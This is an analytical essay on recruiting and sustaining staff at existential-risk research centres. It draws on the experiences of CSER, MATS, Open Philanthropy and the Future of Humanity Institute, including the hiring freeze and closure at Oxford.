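Ó hÉigeartaigh called the post of academic project manager CSER's biggest bottleneck. The manager would coordinate the research, explain it to funders and policymakers, help the postdocs and professors raise money, and help plan the centre's media and policy work. He had done a similar job at FHI, after a doctorate in comparative genomics. 80,000 Hours' *Bringing it all together*, which relies mainly on an interview with him from that period, adds budgets, events and the recruitment of new researchers to these duties.

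80,000 Hours, a careers charity, argued that a hypothetical manager who made each of ten researchers 15 per cent more productive would add as much as one and a half researchers. The case for a manager therefore depends on team size. If a manager costs as much as a postdoc and does no research, a team of ten has to become 10 per cent more productive to justify the post, while a team of three has to become 33 per cent more productive. 80,000 Hours suggested that a manager might still produce half as much research as an ordinary academic, in which case three colleagues would need to improve by only 17 per cent.

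This calculation leaves out the money a coordinator can raise, which matters most when a centre has no researchers. CSER, for example, had its first paid organiser, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two years before its first postdoc arrived. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, Jaan Tallinn's initial donation bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI in 2013, largely for grant applications and building contacts. By April 2014 he was moving from 30 to 80 per cent of full time at CSER. The founders all had other demanding jobs. If they had spent the donation on a researcher, that person would have written papers for a year or so, and the centre might then have run out of money.

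By late 2015 one coordinator was not enough for a growing team. At FHI in 2014, Beckstead recorded two project managers, half of an administrator's time and half of a personal assistant's time for 16 researchers, associates and regular collaborators, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought even that was too few. Catherine Rhodes began managing projects at CSER in 2016, alongside her research on biological risk. That August the centre still had too few people to run it and hoped to recruit another project manager. Most of its grants could not pay for such posts.

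The job is also hard to fill on a university salary. Ó hÉigeartaigh told 80,000 Hours that businesses want roughly the same skills and can pay more. In a later advertisement on PreventionWeb, *Academic Programme Manager, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, CSER offered £39,992 to £50,618 and a three-year contract. The successful candidate would manage the postdocs and budgets, publish research in leading journals, represent the centre in public and look for new funding. CSER extended the deadline. The reason may have been administrative, but few people can do all of those things well, and those who can have other offers.

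Rhodes managed CSER's projects for three years and then served as its executive director from 2019 to 2021, according to CSaP's *Catherine Rhodes*. A centre that hires a coordinator with a research background may therefore also be training a future director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the director's post to be the hardest to fill.

A founder with a secure professorship and free time can postpone hiring a coordinator. Otherwise, a part-time coordinator should probably come before the first postdoc, and a full-time one by about the fourth or fifth researcher. The exact number is a guess, but CSER's experience supports asking for the post in the first large grant application, as CSER did with Templeton, because later project grants may not allow it.

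### Whom newer teams hired first

Teams formed since 2020 have often recruited faster than CSER. CSER's first postdoc started more than four months after the spring deadline, and Wintle was due to start nine months after it.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is a nonprofit that studies global catastrophic risks from the perspective of Spanish-speaking countries. After a pilot project in Spain, *Join Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (Sevilla, 2022) invited applications on 15 December 2022. Eleven weeks later, *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) announced the hires. An anthropologist and a food engineer were in charge of policy work. A lawyer with 11 years in the public sector handled diplomacy, a geologist coordinated the projects, and a business administrator ran operations. The team also included a research affiliate and an intern.

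Two of the five main staff were there to keep the organisation running, whereas CSER's first three recruits were all researchers. Most of the newcomers had experience of government, industry or research in Latin America but had read little about catastrophic risk. The organisers held a reading group, talks by experts and a course on machine learning, and later decided they had scheduled too much training in the first weeks. Within two months the team had published a 60-page report on how Argentina could help prevent famine if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun.

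The speed had drawbacks. The organisers admitted that they relied heavily on board members, who had little time, to check the work, and that some mistakes had probably been published as a result. Hiring capable people from outside the field thus solved the shortage of candidates but not the shortage of experienced reviewers. The team also had only three months of funding when it announced the appointments. Few people would leave a secure job or move country on those terms, and a British university might have needed longer than that to process the paperwork.

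The British government took the opposite approach to experience when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which works only on AI safety. In June 2023 its parent department had one specialist in the most advanced AI, who had paused a doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later the new team had more than 50 years of such experience in total, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023). The Taskforce didn't give the number of people, so 50 years could mean five people with ten years each or 15 with just over three. It had recruited from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute.

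Borrowing senior people helped the Taskforce. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, assisted it for six months. Two founders of a nonprofit joined temporarily on secondment, without giving up their organisation. The Taskforce also appointed a director from the prime minister's office, Ollie Ilott, who had a reputation for building teams. It therefore had an experienced coordinator at about the same time as its first researchers.

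Most university centres could not match the Taskforce's other advantages. It had the prime minister's support, and AI companies had promised its researchers access to their models. Even so, Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that its chair considered persuading leading AI researchers to join the government the hardest part of the work, because of the pay, prestige and chances to learn that AI companies offered. A small centre can copy the Taskforce's use of temporary or part-time appointments. A professor who would never resign a permanent post for a three-year contract might give a new centre one day a week, and could supervise a postdoc in that time.

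The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, also began with one experienced specialist and one organiser. It hired Jess Whittlestone from CSER and its sister centre as head of AI policy, and Gabriella Overödder to run operations and manage its growth from two people to six. Whittlestone already knew the subject and the relevant officials, so CLTR did not need to spend months training her. But the field gained no one, and Cambridge lost the deputy director of its programme on AI risk.

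A university centre with more time can start with students. The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where more than 100 students have taken part in a ten-week summer programme since 2022, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) describes a $380,000 grant that the laboratory received in July 2023 for a postdoctoral fellowship, teaching and the summer programme. Holz could watch students work for ten weeks before encouraging them to continue. A supervisor can learn more from this than from a 1,500-word proposal, but it is a slow way to staff a centre, because an undergraduate who joined in 2022 and went straight on to an American doctorate would be unlikely to apply for a postdoc until near the end of the decade.

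## Selecting among applicants

Most employers choose researchers from written applications and an interview, and neither predicts later work very accurately. Employers can do better by combining several kinds of evidence, but each kind takes time from applicants and from the few senior people able to judge them. The most detailed figures on selection come from an AI safety fellowship and a philanthropic funder, and no university centre in the field appears to have published comparable ones.

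### What a high score predicts

Psychologists judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means the score is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

Suppose a centre has 200 applicants whose research ability is normally distributed, and its selection score correlates 0.4 with ability. The highest of the 200 scores will on average be 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is 0.4, the centre should expect its top scorer's ability to be only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean (0.4 × 2.75). Someone at that level is better than about 86 per cent of the applicants, but well short of the best of the 200.

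The table gives the top scorer's expected ability, in standard deviations above the average, for other cases.

| Correlation with ability | 50 applicants | 200 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.94 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase the expected ability from 1.10 to 1.37. To get the same gain from advertising, the centre would need about 2,000 applicants. This comparison assumes that the extra applicants resemble the first 200, so searching where the best candidates are likely to be could still help.

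Even with a correlation of 0.4 between scores and ability, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the top scorer is less able than the average applicant. The most able applicant would typically rank about 30th, so a panel that interviews only the top ten will usually miss them.

A good selection method used alone can achieve a correlation of about 0.4 with job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the correlation at 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. The correlations vary a lot between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80 per cent run from 0.18 to 0.66, so a carelessly designed one may be little better than an unstructured interview. A combination of six methods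 reached 0.61, but it included personality and integrity tests that few universities would give to postdoc applicants.

These figures are lower than psychologists used to believe. A standard summary from 1998 put work samples at 0.54. Many studies include only people already hired, who differ less from one another than applicants do, which understates a method's value. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers corrected far too much for this.

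Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading, partly because differences between methods may only reflect how narrow each set of samples was. Sackett's team has rejected the criticism. For a centre, a difference of 0.09 is a poor basis for choosing between a work sample and a structured interview, especially as the estimates cover jobs of all kinds and a researcher's best work may take years to appear.

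### Two rounds in numbers

MATS (2026) analysed how it had chosen five cohorts of fellows for its AI safety programme. Each stream, a mentor or group of mentors who choose fellows together, used to review its own applicants. MATS added some central review for one cohort, then fully centralised the process for summer 2026. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and scored the rest. For empirical research, half the score came from research skills, 35 per cent from technical skills and 15 per cent from soft skills. Streams then chose among applicants who had scored well enough.

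Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recruited research analysts in 2018 using a CV screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial (Muehlhauser 2019, *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*). Like many posts in existential risk research, the jobs required people to investigate loosely defined questions, though they were not academic posts.

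| Round | Stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | Applied | 2,203 |
| | Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| | Reached the streams | 804 |
| | Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 |
| | Ranked by a stream | 189 |
| | Received an offer | 126 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Had a very strong CV and seemed committed | More than 100 |
| | Did best on the work tests | 58 |
| | Invited to a trial | 17 |
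| | Took part in the trial | 12 |
| | Hired, including one without a trial | 5 |

MATS's central score agreed moderately with the mentors' choices. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared pairs of empirical applicants, one ranked by a stream and one ranked by none. Among applicants the streams considered, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 68 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. The figure for all empirical applicants was 82 per cent, but that includes people whom the score itself had kept from the mentors.

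It is still unclear whether central review finds better researchers. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors gave the last cohort chosen entirely by streams an average rating of 7.16 out of 10, and the cohort chosen partly by central review 7.52. MATS saw no clear jump in quality, and mentors had not yet rated the first cohort chosen entirely by central review when MATS published the analysis in May 2026.

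The ratings are an imperfect measure too. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but fellows who score well on one tend to score well on all, which MATS attributes to a halo effect. MATS gives fellows a separate review score, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the correlation between this score and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts.

Central review saves mentors from reading every application, but somebody has to run it. MATS's *Program Talent Manager* (2026) offered $130,000 to $200,000 a year for a full-time manager to handle three rounds, with help from contractors. Spread over 300 fellows, that salary comes to less than $700 each. A centre that hires one postdoc a year could not justify a similar post.

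### From eligibility to the written proposal

A centre should probably require only what the funder, the law or the work demands, and assess applicants on everything else. Eligibility rules are easy to apply, so centres may be tempted to add more than they need. Years of experience predict job performance only weakly, which is a reason not to set a minimum.

At the first reading, a panel member may spend a few minutes on each CV, and publications are useful at this stage. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. Publications are less useful when an applicant is changing fields, since their papers may be on crop diseases or arms treaties. The panel member then has to judge the quality of that earlier work, which takes longer than recognising a journal's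 name.

A language model can do some of this reading, but its accuracy can be overstated. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended 97.7 per cent of the applicants whom streams went on to rank. But it had recommended 91 per cent of all pairings of applicant and stream, so it could hardly miss many, and it saved the streams very little reading. Only 3 per cent of its recommendations led to a ranking.

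The central score was much stricter, but MATS let through 14 applicants whose overall scores were too low because they had done well on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who had qualified in the ordinary way. The numbers are tiny, but a centre could do the same by reserving a few interviews for people with one outstanding strength and an unimpressive total score.

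Unlike a CV, a written proposal can show whether an applicant can find a worthwhile question where there is little literature to suggest one. Because a good proposal takes days to write, a centre can ask everyone for an existing piece of work, which takes applicants almost no effort, and request a proposal only from a shortlist.

### Work tests, interviews and references

In a work test, candidates do a small piece of the job. An applicant for a postdoc might have three hours to find the weakest assumption in a flawed estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics. Work tests are fairer to people without famous referees, but good ones are hard to design. Open Philanthropy borrowed some of its tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years, and wrote one of its own. Muehlhauser thought the borrowed tests were fairer and more reliable but less relevant, while the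 new one may have rewarded people who already knew certain ideas.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of MATS's streams and set its applicants a five-hour engineering task. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 people completed it and six received offers. Their results had almost no correlation with MATS's central score (0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already done well on that score, so their scores were similar and could explain little of the difference in their test results. Still, the result suggests that a short work test adds information at a late stage, when the remaining applicants look similar on paper.

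MATS is more doubtful about its standard coding test. In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that, among those admitted, the correlations between scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted. Someone admitted despite a poor coding score must usually have impressed reviewers in another way, and that strength could make up for weak coding and hide the test's value. The results justify giving the test less weight among strong candidates, but they don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

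Applications as a whole are somewhat better predictors. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that they accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. MATS summarises this as under 25 per cent, but two of the three figures are higher. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, so some of the apparent predictive power is probably due to chance.

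In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score each answer on an agreed scale. For a postdoc, a panel might ask about a time when the candidate abandoned a line of research, then present a result from outside the candidate's field and ask what they would check. Panel members should record their scores before discussing them, so that the professor's opinion doesn't sway the others. If three people interview eight candidates for an hour each, the interviews take 24 person-hours plus preparation. Unstructured interviews would take nearly as long and predict job performance much less well.

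References can reveal how someone behaves over years, including how much supervision they need. But referees choose their words carefully, and a panel may learn more about the referee's standing than about the candidate. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of the others. In the one cohort where MATS could check performance, fellows with such a referee scored 7.65 and the others 7.31. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the type of referee did not help predict mentors' evaluations after accounting for the central reviewers' scores. A centre can spare many referees the work by contacting them only for finalists, with specific questions.

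### Trial periods

A trial is the closest an employer can get to watching someone do the job, but it is by far the most expensive stage. Open Philanthropy paid its 12 trial staff a salary for three months, helped them with housing and gave three months' severance to those who did not get an offer. The salaries came to 36 months' pay, and severance for eight people would have added 24, making five years' pay for four appointments. Some of the trial work may have been useful, however. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes the recruitment as a full-year effort.

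Even after the earlier tests, the managers usually needed about two months of the trial to tell who suited the job. Muehlhauser blamed this partly on how much of the work was new to the organisation, which had no finished examples to show people and no settled standard to judge them by. A new existential risk centre would have the same difficulty. The trial staff found the programme more stressful than the managers had realised, and Open Philanthropy did not expect to repeat it on that scale soon.

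Fewer than 1 per cent of applicants explicitly withdrew, but this doesn't show how many people a demanding process deters, because it leaves out those who read the description and never applied. They are likely to include people with secure jobs or young children. A university centre could instead pay two or three finalists to work with their prospective supervisor for a few days. This would reveal less than three months of working together would, but enough to show whether a finalist and the supervisor can discuss a problem productively.

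### Errors the field is prone to

The people who select researchers often belong to the same community as many of the applicants, and may mistake familiarity for ability. Of the 58 people who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, 90 per cent had heard of the job through several sources in the organisation's networks, and none came through unsolicited outreach. Some hiring staff in AI safety ask candidates which events they have attended, a question that an epidemiologist with 20 years' experience but no ties to the community would have trouble answering.

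One argument for this habit is that insiders need less explanation and have often thought about the problem for years, which helps a centre with few supervisors. The small advantage of MATS fellows with AI safety referees is consistent with that. But Open Philanthropy's own test may have favoured people who knew its ideas, so insiders' strong results may partly reflect that familiarity. Sending every candidate the same background reading a week before the test would reduce the insiders' advantage without lowering the standard.

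Elite credentials are another tempting shortcut, particularly when a panel cannot judge the candidate's subject. They contain some information, since a selective department has already assessed the person at length. But at MATS, streams were more likely to rank applicants with a referee from academic machine learning (11.3 per cent against 7.1), although in the earlier cohort, fellows with such a referee received lower ratings than the rest (7.18 against 7.67). This suggests that selectors may have given academic connections too much credit, though there were only 86 fellows, and those without such a referee may have needed some additional strength to get in.

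Employers also have to decide how much commitment should count. MATS asked applicants to rank several risks from AI and compared their answers with its own preferred order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1 per cent of the fifth of applicants who agreed most closely with that order and 3.8 per cent of the fifth who agreed least. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed made almost no difference to whether they were ranked.

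Panels have some reason to ask applicants whether they care about catastrophic risk, since a postdoc who doesn't may use the freedom of the post to write papers that help them return to their old discipline. But applicants can look up the expected answer, and one who honestly disagrees with it may be the person to find a mistake in the field's priorities. A panel could score research ability first, then ask candidates to defend their choice of problem and judge their reasoning regardless of their conclusion.

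AI has made written answers harder to interpret. MATS ran applications through an AI-text detector, which flagged at least one answer from 37 per cent of the applicants it could check. The detector flagged about half the answers to the technical governance questions but only 7 to 12 per cent of the writing samples. Streams ranked 5.1 per cent of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk was flagged, compared with 9.7 per cent of those whose explanation appeared to be their own. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* does not establish whether readers penalised the style or the answers were worse.

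Rejecting every applicant flagged by an AI-detection program would be unfair because these programs make mistakes, especially about people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English. Researchers also use AI in their daily work, so using it well in an application may show a relevant skill. The employer should state what use of AI it allows, then question shortlisted candidates about their proposals in person, because someone who understands an argument can defend it even if they did not draft the text.

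### Referrals and joint recruitment

With selection this inaccurate, many rejected candidates must be as good as the people who got the job. In the example of 200 applicants and a correlation of 0.4, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the person who came fifth is better than the person who came first. If the centre has one post, it makes sense to tell other employers about the next few candidates.

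In 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute planned to refer unsuccessful applicants to each other, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy offered to introduce its strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers. When Muehlhauser wrote, it was too early to count any resulting hires. Applicants can agree to a referral on the application form, but the referring centre may want to wait until its first choice has accepted, and by then the others may have found work. A university will normally still have to run its own competition, so a referral can bring a candidate to its attention but can't guarantee the job.

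Joint recruitment saves effort. MATS already recruits this way for its mentors, and one application can reach dozens of them. Another 87 people avoided a second five-hour test because Anthropic and OpenAI share a stream. Several existential risk centres could advertise together once a year, use one form and one work test, and hold separate interviews. They would need to agree on a date, which is difficult when each post depends on a different grant.

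The main danger of a shared selection process is that one mistake can exclude a good applicant from every participating centre. Suppose two centres each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that both reject that person is 9 per cent if they judge independently, but 30 per cent if they rely on a single decision. A single ranking would also suit MATS's streams imperfectly, because those studying the inner workings of AI models put more weight on mathematics, while those working on how to control AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills.

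Shared candidate lists should therefore include evidence, such as test answers and a supervisor's detailed assessment, but not the verdict. After interviewing employers, MATS proposed standardised mentor evaluations that employers could use in this way. These would be most useful for people whose best work is an unpublished project. However, the halo effect in MATS's existing ratings suggests employers would learn more from a mentor's specific examples than from the scores.

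Rejected candidates can also apply again. For summer 2026, streams ranked 15.2 per cent of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Those who reapply are probably the more promising of the people rejected earlier, so the difference does not measure how much they improved. Employers can help by telling candidates who were nearly selected how close they came, because those who receive only a standard refusal may leave the field.

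## Keeping a research team going inside a university

A university legally employs its centres' researchers, so the faculty that houses a centre can delay or refuse an appointment even if the faculty would not pay the salary. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring when FHI had millions of pounds for new staff. Former staff have written about the dispute at length, but Oxford has published only a short statement, so most of the evidence comes from FHI's side.

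### FHI from three-year project to closure

In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. According to Sandberg, about 60 per cent of its funding up to 2016 came from another part of the university. That support ended in 2015, as the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) explains. By then Bostrom's bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), had attracted much richer donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. FHI had far more money, but its main funder was no longer a body with influence inside Oxford.

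| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI as a three-year project |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants £1.6 million, and FHI starts a programme on the governance of AI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy offers up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the faculty's history |
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's fundraising and hiring |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford |
| Late 2023 | The faculty announces that it will not renew the remaining contracts |
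| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The freeze began late in 2020. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

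The ban on fundraising may also have had exceptions. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.1 million for FHI's early-career researchers, to go through the university, so it evidently still expected Oxford to accept its money.

### Why much of the 2018 grant went unspent

The £13.3 million was a maximum. The donors committed £6 million at the start and reserved the rest for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy made the remaining money conditional on successful hiring, according to its record of the grant, *Future of Humanity Institute*. By January 2021, when it last updated the amount, it had committed $12.3 million (roughly £9.5 million). About £4 million therefore still depended on appointments that FHI had not made.

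Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent but gives no figure. He may be counting both money that Open Philanthropy never released and money that reached Oxford and stayed there. One commentator guessed that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. The guess is probably too high, because Open Philanthropy had committed slightly less than that in total and FHI had been spending the grant for two years. However, FHI also had other funding.

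Sandberg says the money went unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and then imposed the freeze. FHI's short contracts must have made the capacity problem worse. Suppose all 40 staff had two-year contracts and FHI extended about 30 per cent of them, the share Sandberg recalled. Twenty contracts would end each year, and FHI would need 14 new appointments to stay the same size. With five-year contracts it would need five or six. Two-year contracts also made a freeze very damaging, since two years without new appointments would cut a team of 40 to 12.

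The faculty was used to a slower pace. Bostrom told Ough that its attitude was to hire someone to teach ancient philosophy, then replace them when they retired 40 years later. Money could also be slow to arrive. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, an FHI administrator had to read and write 308 emails to get it into the institute's account. At three minutes per email, that is about 15 hours' work.

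Overhead money from the 2018 grant could have paid for more administrators, but it is unclear how much of it the faculty received. If the faculty received very little, it had good reason to see each new FHI post as extra work that nobody was paying for.

### Who could join, and who was in charge

Members of the faculty from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that FHI had to choose some researchers whose work would make sense to those outsiders. He also says FHI found it almost impossible to hire a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He doesn't explain why, but a philosophy panel would have trouble judging a biologist, and the biology department would have little reason to take responsibility for someone working elsewhere. FHI wanted to study AI and engineered pandemics, so this kept out some of the people best able to supervise its junior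 staff.

Oxford's rules also affected the hiring of non-academics. Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, partly by hiring outside software engineers. Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened. An independent nonprofit could probably have signed contracts with the engineers within weeks.

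But FHI also caused some of its own problems. It held few planning meetings and had little formal structure, which suits a team of four better than a team of 40. Sandberg admits that FHI "somewhat failed" to change its organisation as it grew. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there and was at times Bostrom's executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom, the director, wanted uninterrupted time to think, which was part of FHI's appeal to researchers. It also meant that he spent little time on the faculty whose consent he needed.

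Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for early-career researchers, made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well-meaning but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

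For a while, operations staff made up for these weaknesses by working very long hours. Singh sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. A former colleague who had worked in operations wrote that working this way damaged people's health, family lives and sometimes careers. The long hours also hid how many administrators FHI needed, so it was in trouble as soon as one left.

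### Competing explanations for the freeze

Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the faculty had intended the freeze and its other restrictions to stifle FHI's work. Several said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. The administrator who dealt with the 308 emails blamed Oxford without qualification.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011 before running CSER, disagrees. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often over matters with no bearing on its research. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure or told the right person. Because FHI had not been doing this, it had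 created extra work for the administrator. The administrator later gave up part of Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife with a visa problem at an airport.

This is good evidence that cooperation worked in the early 2010s, but weaker evidence about 2020, when FHI was much bigger and had a different faculty chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that relations had become too bad by then for the same approach to succeed. The complaints that Ough collected from the other side are mostly small. FHI staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. None of this seems serious enough to justify stopping a centre from hiring, but several years of such lapses across 40 people could easily persuade an overworked office that FHI wasn't worth the trouble.

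Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty wanted widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. FHI's fame and money therefore did less to win over the faculty than outsiders might expect. FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. FHI staff said Oxford reacted badly to this.

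The freeze began more than two years before the scandal that some people have blamed for the closure, so the scandal cannot have caused it. In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, having learned that a critic was about to release it. In the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone who had contributed to a review of FHI's place in Oxford before the scandal described FHI's relationship with the university as already "highly dysfunctional". The university has not published that review.

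The scandal may still have ruined FHI's chances of rescue. Oxford suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting colleagues until August 2023, when it told him that it did not consider him a racist. During those seven months, staff asked what would happen to the institute, but the university would discuss that only with Bostrom, as director. A few months after he returned, the faculty announced the end of the remaining contracts.

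In its statement on the closure, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's article, receives funding from Open Philanthropy, but the article includes plenty of criticism of FHI.

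A shortage of administrators can explain slow hiring, but it is a less convincing reason for a ban on fundraising, because new grants could have paid for more administrators if the faculty still wanted FHI to grow. The most likely explanation is that the faculty had come to see FHI as a burden and FHI had done too little to change that view. Sandberg accepts that FHI did too little, writing that it had not invested enough in university politics to form a stable relationship.

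### The Research Scholars Programme

FHI's attempt to train its own researchers depended on regular hiring, and the freeze disrupted this attempt early on. Sandberg recalls that many people applied for jobs at FHI, but that they often seemed too absorbed in narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their work with anyone else's. In 2018 Cotton-Barratt launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn and contribute to its work.

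The programme probably also helped FHI recruit people without the usual academic record. Oxford's expectations for postdocs made such people very hard to appoint, but a training programme could reasonably choose them for their promise. However, Sandberg does not give this as the reason for starting the programme, and the scholars still needed university posts.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended £1.3 million for hiring future scholars. That would pay for about 12 people for two years at the earlier estimate of a Cambridge research associate's salary and employer contributions, if the university took nothing for overheads. The programme opened applications for its third cohort that August (Hadshar, 2020, *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*). A few months later the freeze stopped FHI from taking on new scholars. A two-year programme that misses one annual intake loses half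 its participants, and after two missed intakes nobody is left to show newcomers how it works.

Some scholars did valuable work. Two helped the AI researcher Owain Evans create a test of whether AI models give truthful answers. Major developers were still using the test when Ough wrote. Sandberg says FHI's junior researchers generally went on to great things. Many were presumably exceptional before they arrived, so their later success is only weak evidence that two years at FHI caused it.

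### Leaving the university

The political scientist Allan Dafoe started FHI's AI governance team in 2017, and it grew into the institute's biggest team. In 2021 it became the first large part of FHI to leave, forming an independent organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has been very successful since.

An independent centre no longer needs a faculty's consent to hire, but it has to run a payroll, rent offices, manage its legal risks and obtain a licence to sponsor visas for foreign staff. It cannot award doctorates, and it may find it harder to win grants meant for universities. These drawbacks were probably acceptable to the governance team because donors were keen to fund its subject and, after four years, it had a leader and a reputation that did not depend entirely on Oxford's name. A new group with two unknown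 postdocs would find independence harder.

The rest of FHI considered leaving too, but its staff valued their connection with Oxford. They discussed hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these plans succeeded. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough offers no evidence for this.

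Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI still had its governance team, most of its researchers and a donor willing to pay for more. By 2023 it had far fewer people to move. If a centre waits until its host will no longer negotiate, it may be too late to leave.

A team can also stay inside the university while donors pay for its administration through an outside charity. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK. The charity could presumably employ people or buy services without going through the faculty. This would have helped with events, travel and fundraising, but Oxford still had to approve every research post.

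### Joining a larger institute

CSER belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the University of Cambridge describes as supporting both research and teaching. A larger institute can share administrators among its centres, and its director can negotiate with the university for all of them. It can also find a place for a computer scientist or an ecologist more easily than a philosophy faculty can. These advantages are plausible, but they may not be why CSER has survived, since it also has students and a wider range of funders than FHI had.

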